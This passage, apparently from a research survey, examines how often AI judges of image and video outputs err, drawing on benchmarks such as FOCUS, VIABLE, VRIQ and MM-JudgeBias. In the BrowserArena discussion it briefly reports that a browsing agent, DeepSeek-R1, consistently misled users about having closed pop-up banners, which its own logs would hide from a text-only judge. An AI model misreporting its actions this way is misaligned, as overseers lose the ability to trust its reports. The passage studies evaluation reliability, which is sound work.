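So even the best of these captioners made a mistake in roughly one caption out of four. Most of these mistakes won't affect a given verdict, since the judge uses only the part of the caption that bears on the claim. But attributes were the most common source of error for many of the models, and captions often omit them too. The benchmark left out sentences that annotators could not settle, such as those about objects too small to recognise. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 labels and found about 3% of them wrong, which is nearly half the lowest measured error rate of 6.5%.

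A text-only judge can't rely on wrong sentences sounding odd. Saito and colleagues paired captions with random images and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. On average, the probability was higher for wrong sentences than for correct ones. The captioners' mistakes tended to be things one would expect to find in such a picture, so the text alone gives a judge no sign that they are wrong.

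### When text works better than the image

Two studies from 2025 found that model judges agreed better with people when the models read text than when they saw the image. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with correct Chinese descriptions of photographs, changing one character in each to introduce an error, such as turning a man's yellow top purple. The errors concerned a person's age or gender, or the colour or type of their clothing. Twenty-five students rated the wrong descriptions from 0 to 100, sometimes next to the photograph and sometimes next to the correct description. Four language models did the same, two of them with text only.

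The table shows how closely the models' ratings followed those of people who saw the photograph. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the ratings, while Pearson correlation also accounts for the distances between them.

| Judge | Compared the description with | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | correct text | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | correct text | 0.75 | 0.69 |
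| Doubao | correct text | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Doubao | photograph | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | correct text | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | photograph | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The text-only models ranked the errors more like people did, and so did GPT-4o and Doubao when given text instead of the photograph. The advantage of text almost disappears on Pearson correlation, and the main experiment used only eight photographs.

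Correlation also doesn't show how lenient the judges were. People gave descriptions with the wrong age about 53 points when they saw the photograph and 51 when they read the correct text. GPT-4o gave them about 46 points with the photograph and 78 with the text. A pipeline that flagged GPT-4o scores below 60 would catch a typical age error with the photograph and miss it with the text. DeepSeek-V3 also treated colour errors as about as serious as age errors, while people who saw the photograph scored colour errors 20 points lower.

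The text in this experiment was much better than a caption, because people had written it and it always contained the detail that the error changed. In the worked example, this would be a caption that always mentions the dog's direction and is always right. Every description the judges rated was also wrong, so the experiment measured how they ranked errors, not whether they could tell a wrong description from a correct one.

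The other study, *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), compared AI agents that carry out tasks on live websites. People watched two agents attempt the same task and voted for the better one or declared a tie. On 25 of these tasks, GPT-4o agreed with the vote 79% of the time when it read the agents' written logs, 68% when it also received screen recordings and 48% when it had only the recordings.

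The difference between 79% and 68% is about three tasks. The votes were also a noisy standard. When a new group judged the same 25 tasks, their majority agreed with the original vote only 63.2% of the time, mostly because people differed on when to call a tie.

The logs list the agent's goals and actions rather than describing what was on the screen. Goals and actions matter more than fine visual detail for choosing the better attempt, but the agent wrote the log itself, so it may be inaccurate. Anupam and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which could not see the screenshots, consistently misled users about having closed pop-up banners. A judge that read only its log would have had little evidence that these claims were false.

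### When the captioner resembles the target

The worked example assumed that the caption is equally good whether the target is right or wrong. If the captioner and the target tend to overlook the same things, captions will be worst on the images where the target errs. Suppose captions still mention the dog's direction for 60% of all images, but for only 20% of the 100 images where the target is wrong, and half of those 20 mentions are right.

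If the judge passes claims that the caption neither confirms nor contradicts, it now catches 10 of the 100 errors instead of 54. If it flags those claims, it still catches 90, but among about 46,000 flags. Specificity hardly changes, because the target is right on nearly all the images. Testing the captioner on ordinary images would not reveal the problem either. When the captioner makes the same false claim as the target, describing a right-facing dog as facing left, the judge passes the error under both policies.

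Captioners seem to fail on the same details. One *CaptionQA* question asks whether the canopy above a scooter is open or closed. It is open, but the reader didn't get this right from any of the 24 models' captions. For 25.2% of the questions about ordinary photographs, fewer than half of the models' captions led to the right answer, and for another 47.5%, at least 80% did. If the captioners had failed independently of one another, those shares would have been about 2% and 8%, by a rough calculation from the models' separate scores. Part of the overlap must come from the reader, which was the same for every captioner, and from the few questions with a wrong answer key. But the gap is large, which suggests that switching captioners will often leave the same details missing.

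In Kumar's pipeline, the target wrote its claims from Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of the frames, and the verifier checked them against new descriptions of the same frames by the same model. If Qwen2-VL-2B mistook a rabbit for a squirrel both times, the target would claim that there was a squirrel and the new caption would support it. The 19 claims that passed on ordinary questions therefore show that the captioner's two sets of descriptions agreed, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the film. The errors that the verifier caught came from the trick questions, not from the captioner. A captioner from another developer would remove this direct dependence, although it might still share a vision encoder with the target.

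## How often do vision-language judges get it wrong?

A vision-language judge sees the image directly, so it doesn't depend on a captioner to mention the right detail. Researchers have measured its mistakes in two main ways, which count different things as mistakes and use errors of very different difficulty, so the results seem to contradict each other. When researchers plant errors in good outputs, strong judges fail to react to between a quarter and just over half of the errors. When they compare a judge's verdicts with those of people, the two can agree more than 90% of the time.

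### Planted errors

Khan and colleagues built FOCUS, a benchmark of 4,089 altered outputs. They took 600 questions about images and 750 image-generation prompts from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro Image generated pictures from the prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the answers to introduce errors. It also wrote editing instructions that Gemini 3 Pro Image followed to introduce errors into the pictures. The 39 kinds of error range from calling a knife a cleaver to making a shadow point toward the light.

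Human annotators compared the altered outputs with the originals and found that 3,097 of the alterations introduced a real error that should lower the score. The other 992 were harmless changes, such as paraphrases, and are used to test for false alarms. The annotators discarded errors that were too obvious, so the remaining ones are fairly subtle.

The table gives four judges' miss rates in percent. Each range covers four prompt styles: a plain request, a rubric that explains the scores, a list of separate scales such as accuracy and completeness, and scales with a rubric for each.

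| Judge | Text, one answer | Text, two answers | Text, with reference | Picture, one | Picture, two | Picture, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–37 | 12–13 | 15 | 32–46 | 18–34 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26–45 | 15–17 | 19 | 34–54 | 24–32 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25–48 | 15–23 | 20 | 38–56 | 24–36 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 33–41 | 14–15 | 22 | 47–55 | 25–33 | 28 |

The definition of a miss depends on the task. When the judge scored one output at a time, a miss means it gave the altered output the same score as the original. When it compared the two, a miss means it failed to pick the original. In the reference columns, the judge received the original as a reference answer, and a miss means it still gave the altered output full marks.

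Judges missed far fewer errors when comparing two outputs than when scoring one. But a search for unknown failures usually has to score one answer at a time, which is the weakest of the three modes.

When judges scored text answers one at a time, they had the most trouble with wrong visual details, such as an object, its colour or its position, and with wrong context, such as calling a kimono a sari. In pictures, the hardest errors for them were those that broke physical laws or common sense, and the easiest were clashes in the scene as a whole, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon.

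Letting the judge reason for longer did not reliably help. With separate scales and rubrics, judges that reasoned more missed fewer errors in text answers. For images, a medium amount of reasoning worked best, and judges missed many errors at the highest setting. In comparisons, more reasoning generally made the judges worse. Khan and colleagues could not explain this because the judges' reasoning was hidden.

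A judge can also detect an error without changing the score. To measure how often this happened, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the Gemini judge's written explanations for any mention of a mistake. This turned up only a few more detected errors, mostly in runs where the judge had scored a single output. So the judges usually missed the error altogether.

### Scores also change when nothing is wrong

In the single-output runs, FOCUS counts any change in the score as a detection, even an increase. The results for harmless edits show how much this rule matters. The next table gives the share of text answers whose score changed after an edit.

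| Judge | Planted error, plain prompt | Harmless edit, plain prompt | Planted error, separate scales | Harmless edit, separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 57% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 52% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 57% | 75% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59% | 50% | 67% | 58% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude changed their scores about as often for a harmless edit as for a real error. Khan and colleagues recommend separate scales because they reduce misses, from 44% to 28% for GPT-5.4. But separate scales also raised the share of harmless edits that changed GPT-5.4's score, from 52% to 72%. A judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one, so much of the apparent improvement may be noise. For pictures, the gap between how often planted errors and harmless edits changed the score was somewhat larger, at 5 to 14 points.

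The judges may still be better than this table suggests, because its percentages don't separate rises in score from falls. If real errors mostly lower the score, while harmless edits raise it as often as they lower it, the direction of the change would help distinguish the two.

The runs with a reference don't have this ambiguity, because anything short of full marks is a penalty. If we count every penalty as a flag, the judges' sensitivity for text answers was 78% to 85%, but their specificity was only 17% to 26%. Sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that flags at random, was 0.02 to 0.05 for text and 0.05 to 0.09 for pictures.

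A pipeline would probably do better than that in practice. It could set a lower threshold that ignores the loss of a single point. The prompt also asked how closely the output matched the reference, which encourages a judge to penalise harmless differences. The harmless edits began as attempts to insert an error, so they probably look more suspicious than an ordinary correct answer. Even so, a miss rate from this benchmark means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

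Comparing two outputs has a similar drawback. When the edit was harmless, the judges called the two text answers equally good in only 12% to 23% of cases, and the two pictures in 11% to 35%. Otherwise they nearly always picked a winner. This also makes their miss rates look better than they should, because a judge that overlooks a real error and picks a winner anyway will choose the original about half the time by luck. Gemini's 12% miss rate on text could therefore mean that it overlooked as many as 24% of the errors, close to the 28% it missed when scoring answers one at a time. Khan and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, which guards against a preference for the first or second position but doesn't remove the effect of luck.

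### Who made the errors

Gemini was the best judge in most of the tests, but it also wrote the original answers and planted the errors. This may have given it an advantage, or it may simply be the best judge. Any advantage was not large enough to make it best in every test, since Claude missed fewer errors (25% against Gemini's 28%) when the judges scored text answers one at a time on separate scales.

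A general preference for its own writing can't explain much of Gemini's lead, because Gemini wrote both the original answers and the altered versions, and the two share most of their words. The choice of errors is a more likely source of bias. Gemini had to get a detail right before it could change it into an error. If it had misread which way a dog was facing, its original answer would have been wrong, and human reviewers would probably have noticed. The planted errors therefore mostly concern details that Gemini can see.

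When Gemini is the model being judged, its real mistakes would mostly concern details it can't see or interpret. A judge built on Gemini could do very well on FOCUS and still miss most of those mistakes. The same limit applies to any test in which one model plants the errors and a closely related model judges them.

The results also depend on how closely the altered output resembles the reference. In the main experiment, each picture with an error was an edited copy of the reference. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a newly generated correct picture, Gemini's miss rate fell from 22% to 16% and Qwen's from 28% to 17%. The judges seem to have overlooked some errors because the two pictures were nearly identical. For text answers, a new, reworded reference raised the miss rates slightly, Gemini's from 15% to 19% and Qwen's from 22% to 23%.

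### Naming the error

Two other benchmarks require the judge to identify the type of error in an output. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers answers to questions that a blind or partially sighted person might ask about a video, such as whether the path ahead is clear. The videos show outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted 12 types of error into good answers. In one example, it left out a seating area and falsely claimed the path was safe.

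The judge then had two guesses to name the type of error. GPT-5.4 was right 52.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%, while five small open models were right between 14.9% and 24.6% of the time. Two random guesses among the 12 types would be right 16.7% of the time. When an answer contained two planted errors, GPT-5.4 named at least one of them in 78.9% of cases and both in 20.6%. Random guessing would name at least one in about 32% of cases and both in about 1.5%.

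These rates may include cases where the judge saw that an answer was wrong but misnamed the problem, so they aren't miss rates. Misnaming the problem wouldn't matter in a pipeline that only needs a pass or a flag. Even a perfect judge could not have scored 100%, because some of the altered answers didn't contain the intended error. Two members of the team checked 200 of these answers and found the intended error in 94.8% of them and an additional, unintended one in 6.8%.

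The most difficult types of error to detect were omitted evidence, internal contradictions and failures to ask the user for clarification. An omission is hard to detect because every sentence in the answer can be true. Besides checking each claim against the video, the judge has to work out what the answer should have contained.

Zhao and colleagues also had the judges choose between a good answer and one with a planted error, in both orders. GPT-5.4 chose the good answer both times in 65.4% of pairs, and Claude did so in 50.2%. When comparing text answers in FOCUS, GPT-5.4 picked the original about 84% of the time. The count in *VIABLE* is stricter, and videos are probably harder than single images, but the difference shows that a judge's error rate on one kind of material is a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

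Part of the problem is that judges don't always give the same verdict on the same answer. Across three runs with some randomness in the model's output, GPT-5.4 gave the same diagnosis every time in only 65.9% of cases, compared with 90.3% for Claude. GPT-5.4 was the more accurate of the two but the less stable. This instability makes noise a more plausible explanation for some of the changed scores in FOCUS, although Khan and colleagues turned the randomness off where they could.

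Someone without a correct answer could ask the judge to answer the question itself, then compare its answer with the target's. Another test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this is risky. The judges chose between the dataset's good answer and their own. GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer, regardless of the order in which the two were shown, in 94.2% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 87.8% and Claude in 73.3%. Many of these choices may have been right, since a 2026 model can easily write a better answer than the dataset's, so these percentages are not error rates. But a judge that almost always prefers its own answer will miss the target's mistakes whenever it makes the same ones.

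The judges' diagnoses were 4.6 points more accurate on average when they were given visual evidence extracted with other tools and a step-by-step procedure for checking each type of error. Even with this help, the best judges were still wrong in a large share of cases.

The other benchmark, *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), covers reasoning more broadly. It contains 1,997 examples of faulty reasoning about images and text, each with a single error, from 24 subject areas. The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the type of error in 66.65% of them. As in *VIABLE*, the model probably detected some of the remaining errors but misclassified them.

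### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors are a useful test only if judges react to them roughly as they do to real ones. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on both. Its benchmark has 3,712 pairs of responses to visual reasoning questions, and the judge chooses the better response in each pair.

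For the planted errors, they chose fairly easy questions that several models had answered correctly. They then inserted a flaw, such as a misreading of the image, into the reasoning of one response but kept its final answer correct. For the real errors, they had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V) answer the same questions many times and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The table shows how often four of the judges made the right choice. Guessing would give 50%.

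| Judge | Planted misreading of the image | Real error, responses from two models | Real error, responses from one model | Bare correct answer against wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 87.2% | 73.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 96.8% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 63.6% | 54.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 80.8% | 57.7% | 2.7% |

GPT-5 detected nearly every planted misreading but was only slightly better than guessing at telling a model's correct response from the same model's incorrect one. (The middle columns are for short responses. With long ones, its results were 62.6% and 58.5%.) The comparison isn't quite fair, because the planted errors are in easy questions and the real ones are in questions that at least one strong model got wrong. But in a search for failures, the judge also has to assess mistakes that are mostly on difficult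 inputs, so a test that plants errors in easy inputs will overstate how well it does.

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better. The general-purpose models also had to give their verdicts without writing out their reasoning first, which may have made the ones that don't reason internally less accurate.

The strangest results are in the last column, where all the judges did much worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues took questions that all four generating models had failed and paired a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long, wrong chain of reasoning. LLaVA-1.6, one of the weakest models in the study, came closest to chance, at 35.5%.

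Judges seem to favour answers with reasoning over answers without it, which would explain part of this result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the four models that had failed these questions, so it was probably inclined to accept the answer that the wrong reasoning led to. GPT-5 was not one of the four and still chose the correct answer only 20.6% of the time. Either the preference for answers with reasoning is strong enough to account for the result, or GPT-5 also couldn't answer these questions.

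These pairs make up about a quarter of the benchmark and lower the overall scores a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 64.8%, but would have scored about 79% without them. The benchmark's average therefore depends heavily on how many pairs of each kind it contains.

### Agreement with people

The second kind of measurement has people and the judge assess the target's ordinary outputs, then counts how often they agree. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) did this with visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Five target models each described 209 puzzles, for 1,045 descriptions in total. The judge, GPT-5.2, was given the puzzle, a human-verified description and the target's description, and decided whether the target had correctly reported what the image showed. It agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of the descriptions, with a kappa of 0.86.

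This good result comes mostly from the weakest target, LLaVA-1.6, a small model from 2024. The judge flagged 184 of its 209 descriptions and disagreed with people on just 6 of them. The stronger targets made fewer mistakes, and the judge agreed with people much less on those.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the judge's sensitivity for each target. Every disagreement is either a false alarm or a miss. Sensitivity would be lowest if all the disagreements about a target were misses, and it would then equal the number of flags divided by the sum of flags and disagreements.

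| Target | Flagged by the judge | Disagreements with people | Possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 184 | 6 | 97–100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79 | 23 | 77–100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 13 | 70–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 17 | 65–100% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 50% |

For GPT-4o the arithmetic leaves only one value. Suppose that people agreed with t of the judge's 16 flags. The other 16 − t flags were false alarms, so the remaining t disagreements must be misses. The judge therefore missed exactly as many errors as it caught (unless it caught none), which is a sensitivity of 50%. Its agreement with people on these descriptions was still 92.3%, because nearly all of them were correct. The kappa for GPT-4o alone can't have been higher than 0.63. (By the same counts, the kappa for all five targets is at most 0.85, slightly below the published 0.86.)

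This explains much of the apparent contradiction with the results on planted errors. Each altered output in FOCUS contains one subtle error, because the annotators removed the obvious ones. In *VRIQ*, more than half of the flagged descriptions came from a model that often misunderstood the whole puzzle. A judge can be excellent on such descriptions and mediocre on subtle errors, and its average score will mostly reflect whichever kind is more common.

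The judge in *VRIQ* also had an easier task than it would have in most pipelines. It had a verified description of every puzzle and instructions to accept small omissions. The puzzles were limited to those that can be described in words, which excluded rotated figures and 3D shapes. A search for new failures would have no verified descriptions, and it couldn't leave out inputs that are hard to describe.

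A reference doesn't guarantee good agreement, however. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, had GPT-4o grade descriptions of charts from scientific papers, using the chart, an expert's description and a checklist of 11 to 15 items. People graded 120 of the same descriptions, which covered 30 charts and four target models. GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with theirs and were 15 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The people's scores were much closer to one another, differing by 7.6 points on average across 39 descriptions that two of them had graded.

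GPT-4o, the judge, marked down the best model the most, scoring GPT-5.2's descriptions about 26 points lower than people did. The gap was 9 points for Gemma 3, a much weaker model. With Mistral Large 3 as the judge, the correlation rose to 0.65 and the average difference fell to about 10 points, so some of the disagreement was specific to GPT-4o.

The types of error are more informative than the scores. The next table counts the descriptions in which people, the judge or both reported an error of each type. F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, is 1 when the judge and the people flag exactly the same descriptions.

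| Type of error | People | Judge | Both | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 90 | 118 | 90 | 100% | 76% | 0.87 |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 | 85% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Wrong visual attribute | 68 | 78 | 51 | 75% | 65% | 0.70 |
| Misread axis or legend | 17 | 20 | 7 | 41% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Missing visual feature | 11 | 110 | 11 | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Hallucinated content | 30 | 3 | 2 | 7% | 67% | 0.12 |

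The judge reported a factual error in 118 of the 120 descriptions. Its F1 of 0.87 for these errors is barely higher than the 0.86 it would have scored by flagging all 120 without reading them. The judge was more useful for specific mistakes that it could check against the chart, such as a wrong number. It also reported missing features ten times as often as people did, perhaps because the checklist led it to treat every item as required.

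The judge reported hallucinations in only 2 of the 30 descriptions in which people found them. Oamen and colleagues conclude that it accepts plausible inventions as valid. It may have recorded a few of the hallucinations as another type of error, since it found something wrong with almost every description. But someone relying on its reports to learn how the target models fail would conclude that they hardly ever hallucinate.

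### Ranking models is easier than judging answers

Many studies validate a judge by checking whether it ranks models in the same order as people do. This is a much weaker requirement than being right about each answer. Oamen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings for the four models that people graded, which means the judge swapped two neighbouring models and otherwise matched the human order. Yet its scores for individual descriptions correlated with people's at just 0.58.

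A second check in the same study shows this more clearly. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 both graded eight models' answers to questions about the charts. They gave different grades to about one answer in eight but ranked the models identically. Mistral's scores were a few points higher for nearly all of them. When a judge's mistakes affect all models about equally, they don't change the ranking.

This doesn't help a search for failures, which reports individual outputs and groups them by what went wrong. Each verdict therefore matters, and a mistake that the judge makes consistently will look like a pattern. If a judge never recognises hallucinated content, averaging over more charts won't help.

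Rankings can also hide differences in how harshly the judge scores each model. If two models are similar in quality, a judge that is 26 points too harsh on one and 9 points too harsh on the other could rank them in the wrong order.

### When the human label is wrong

All of these figures measure judges against human verdicts, which can be wrong. Human mistakes matter most when the target is rarely wrong. Suppose the target is wrong on 5% of its outputs, people mislabel 3% of all outputs at random, and the judge is perfect. Of every 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and people flag 48.5 of them on average. They also flag 28.5 of the 950 correct outputs. The judge rightly passes those 28.5, but they count as missed errors, so its measured sensitivity is 63%. If the target were wrong half the time, the same judge's measured sensitivity would be 97%.

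A labelling error of about 3% is realistic, since Saito and colleagues found a similar rate when they rechecked their labels for errors in captions. The 50% sensitivity for GPT-4o's descriptions in *VRIQ* may therefore be due as much to the annotators' errors as to the judge's.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, label all 1,045 descriptions without seeing GPT-5.2's verdicts. The two judges disagreed on about 27 descriptions, while GPT-5.2 and the human annotators disagreed on 75. So in at least about 48 of those 75, Claude's label matched GPT-5.2's rather than the human one.

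The judges may have been right in those cases, or they may have made the same mistake. Both used the same reference description, which GPT-5.2 had drafted and a human had reviewed. If the reviewer missed an error in the draft, both judges would have compared the target's description with the same wrong reference. Only rechecking the 48 descriptions would show which explanation is correct.

Planted errors reduce the need for labels, because the experimenter knows what changed, but they don't remove it. Khan and colleagues accept imperfect original answers on the grounds that only a drop in the score matters. But if the judge has already marked the original down for a mistake, a second mistake may not lower the score further, and the judge will be counted as missing an error in an answer it had correctly criticised.

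Wrong labels distort a test set most when it consists of items that models "failed", as the recheck of PaliGemma's supposed hallucinations on POPE showed. The bare-answer pairs of Chen and colleagues may have the same problem, because they come from questions on which every generating model disagreed with the answer key.

Suppose 2% of the answer keys are wrong and all the models fail on 10% of the questions. If the models mostly give the true answer to the questions with a wrong key, nearly all of those questions will be counted as failures, and they will make up close to a fifth of all the failures. A judge that prefers the reasoning marked wrong on those questions is right, but the benchmark counts its choice as an error. This can't explain a score of 4.4%, but it could explain some of the gap between the judges and a perfect score.

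A fair estimate of the judge's error rate requires people to recheck the items on which the judge and the label disagree, as well as a random sample of those on which they agree. If people recheck only the disagreements, every correction will favour the judge, and items on which the labeller and the judge made the same mistake will still count as correct verdicts. The sample of agreements has to be large because mistakes are much rarer there.

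## Do the judges look at the image?

A judge that receives the image can still reach its verdict without using it. A vision-language judge is largely a language model, so it can rely on what it has learned from text about what is usually true, such as that dogs have four legs. It can also rely on the target's answer for a description of the image. If the answer is "The dog is facing left, toward the ball", the judge can repeat that description, find nothing odd in it and pass the answer, and its explanation may sound the same as if it had checked the image.

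In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included the kind of extra instructions benchmarks often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Four models also took six standard benchmarks without the images and kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, because many of the questions are multiple-choice. But the descriptions the models gave with their answers looked no different from descriptions of real images.

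A judge's written explanation is poor evidence that the judge used the image. If an image fails to upload, a pipeline may keep producing normal-looking verdicts.

### A preference for the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges with and without the image. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question about an image and was scored on how often it agreed with people. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about 4 percentage points, and two judges did slightly better without it on one of the benchmarks.

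The judges seemed to rely instead on informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply in facts, explanations or examples. In one case, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The correct answer was that no name was visible, but the judge chose the other, which gave an invented name supposedly inscribed on a bench. When the same model was given the question directly, it answered that the image didn't show the name.

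Zou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and both answers, but not the image, and asked which answer was more informative, regardless of correctness. Human annotators did the same for 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them. Zou and colleagues define informativeness bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

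For GPT-4o, the two accuracies were 85.3% and 26.3%, a bias of 59 points. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o chose the more informative one 73.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 60.7% of the time. Zou and colleagues describe these as cases where the more informative answer is wrong. This is probably true of most, but people can also reject an answer because it is long and misses the point.

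Longer answers tend to be more informative, so the judges might just have been favoring longer answers. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair without adding information, and kept only pairs whose lengths were then within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias as a judge fell from 59 to about 45 points, so length explains only part of it.

A rule that always picked the more informative answer would agree with people on 68% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, slightly more than the best of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested in their usual setup (67.6%). So we can't tell from a judge's overall accuracy on this benchmark whether it uses the image.

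This also weakens the test without images. If the text alone settles most pairs, the image can't add much, even for a judge that uses it well. The image helped more on the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer.

### How BIRCH works

As a remedy, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the question itself and then compare the candidates with its own answer. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8%, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge had begun to reject true details that its own answer didn't mention, such as the position of a road sign. When given a caption, the judge made the opposite mistake. It still accepted the invented name because the caption of the park picture didn't mention whether a name was visible.

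Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each candidate against the image, corrects mistakes and removes unsupported claims, with an explanation. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor. Every detail in the candidates should now appear in the anchor, either confirmed or corrected.
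3. It compares the original candidates with the anchor and picks the better one.

The first two steps take one extra call to the model. In a timing test, this raised the average time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. The table shows accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge with and without BIRCH.

| Judge | People preferred the less informative answer | Same pairs, with BIRCH | All pairs | All pairs, with BIRCH |
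|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 45.3% | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.3% | 52.0% | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 29.3% | 50.7% | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 33.3% | 46.2% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 39.1% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 63.1% |

BIRCH raised overall accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across all eight judges and both benchmarks. But on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, it only raised accuracy from far below chance to about chance.

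BIRCH can fail at either stage. In one example, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but one candidate gave 5.2 million and the judge copied the mistake into the anchor. In another, the question was what a balloon was filled with. The anchor was accurate, but the judge still chose the more informative candidate, which never named the gas. Weaker models also gained less, since a judge can't correct a detail it misreads.

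A search for failures usually has only one answer to check. It could still use the first step by having the judge correct the target's answer and flagging any answer in which the judge changed a fact. Zou and colleagues did not test this. Correcting the answer would at least make the judge check the details one at a time, but it wouldn't catch misreadings that the judge shares with the target.

### Removing or replacing the evidence

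*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models on scoring single answers, which is closer to what a search requires. Each judge gave an answer a score y from 1 to 10, based on the question and the image. It then scored the same answer again after one of nine changes, giving ŷ. Five changes destroy evidence that the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four affect only irrelevant features, so the score should stay the same.

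There is a separate measure for each group, averaged over the items:

- Bias-Deviation = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), leaving out items where y was already 1. It is 1 if the score falls to the minimum and 0 if it doesn't fall.
- Bias-Conformity = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y). It is 1 if the score doesn't change.

Suppose a judge scores a response 9, then 8 when the image is completely black. Bias-Deviation is 1/8, or 0.125, which is poor because the score barely fell even though the picture was gone. If the score had fallen from 9 to 8 after a harmless change to the image, Bias-Conformity would be 0.875.

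| Change | Measure | Average for all judges |
|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | Deviation | 0.287 |
| No question | Deviation | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | Deviation | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | Deviation | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | Deviation | 0.516 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | Conformity | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Conformity | 0.905 |
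| Image altered without changing its meaning | Conformity | 0.835 |
| Words related to the question written on the image | Conformity | 0.874 |

The clearest contrast is that the judges penalized responses to an unrelated question more heavily than responses about an unrelated image. Nearly all the judges lowered their scores to the minimum when a response didn't answer the question, which a judge can tell from the text alone. When the response described a different image, which a judge can notice only by looking at the image, scores fell on average only about half as far as they could have.

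The judges' deviations varied widely. With an unrelated image, the deviation was 0.296 for GPT-5.1, 0.955 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.959 for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning turned on. With a black image, it was 0.192 for GPT-5.1, 0.912 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.680 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three were among the strongest models of late 2025, so general ability is a poor guide to whether a judge uses the image.

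Lee and colleagues also average all nine measures into a single reliability score, which makes weak judges look better than they are. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 on the five deviation measures and 1 on the four conformity measures, for an average of 0.44. The judges' average was 0.68, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.57.

Even at a conformity of 0.835, a harmless change to the image moved the score by roughly one point on average, which is enough to turn a pass into a flag if the score is near the threshold.

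Most models that could run with or without reasoning had higher average scores when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but Qwen3-VL-8B did worse. Instructing the judge to inspect each input in turn raised GPT-5 mini's average from 0.61 to 0.65 and a Qwen3-VL judge's from 0.66 to 0.73. Models trained specifically as critics were still weak on the same tests as the other models.

A judge forced to give a number cannot indicate that the image is missing, so Lee and colleagues let three judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for 6.5% to 26% of the items, and their overall scores on the remaining items changed little.

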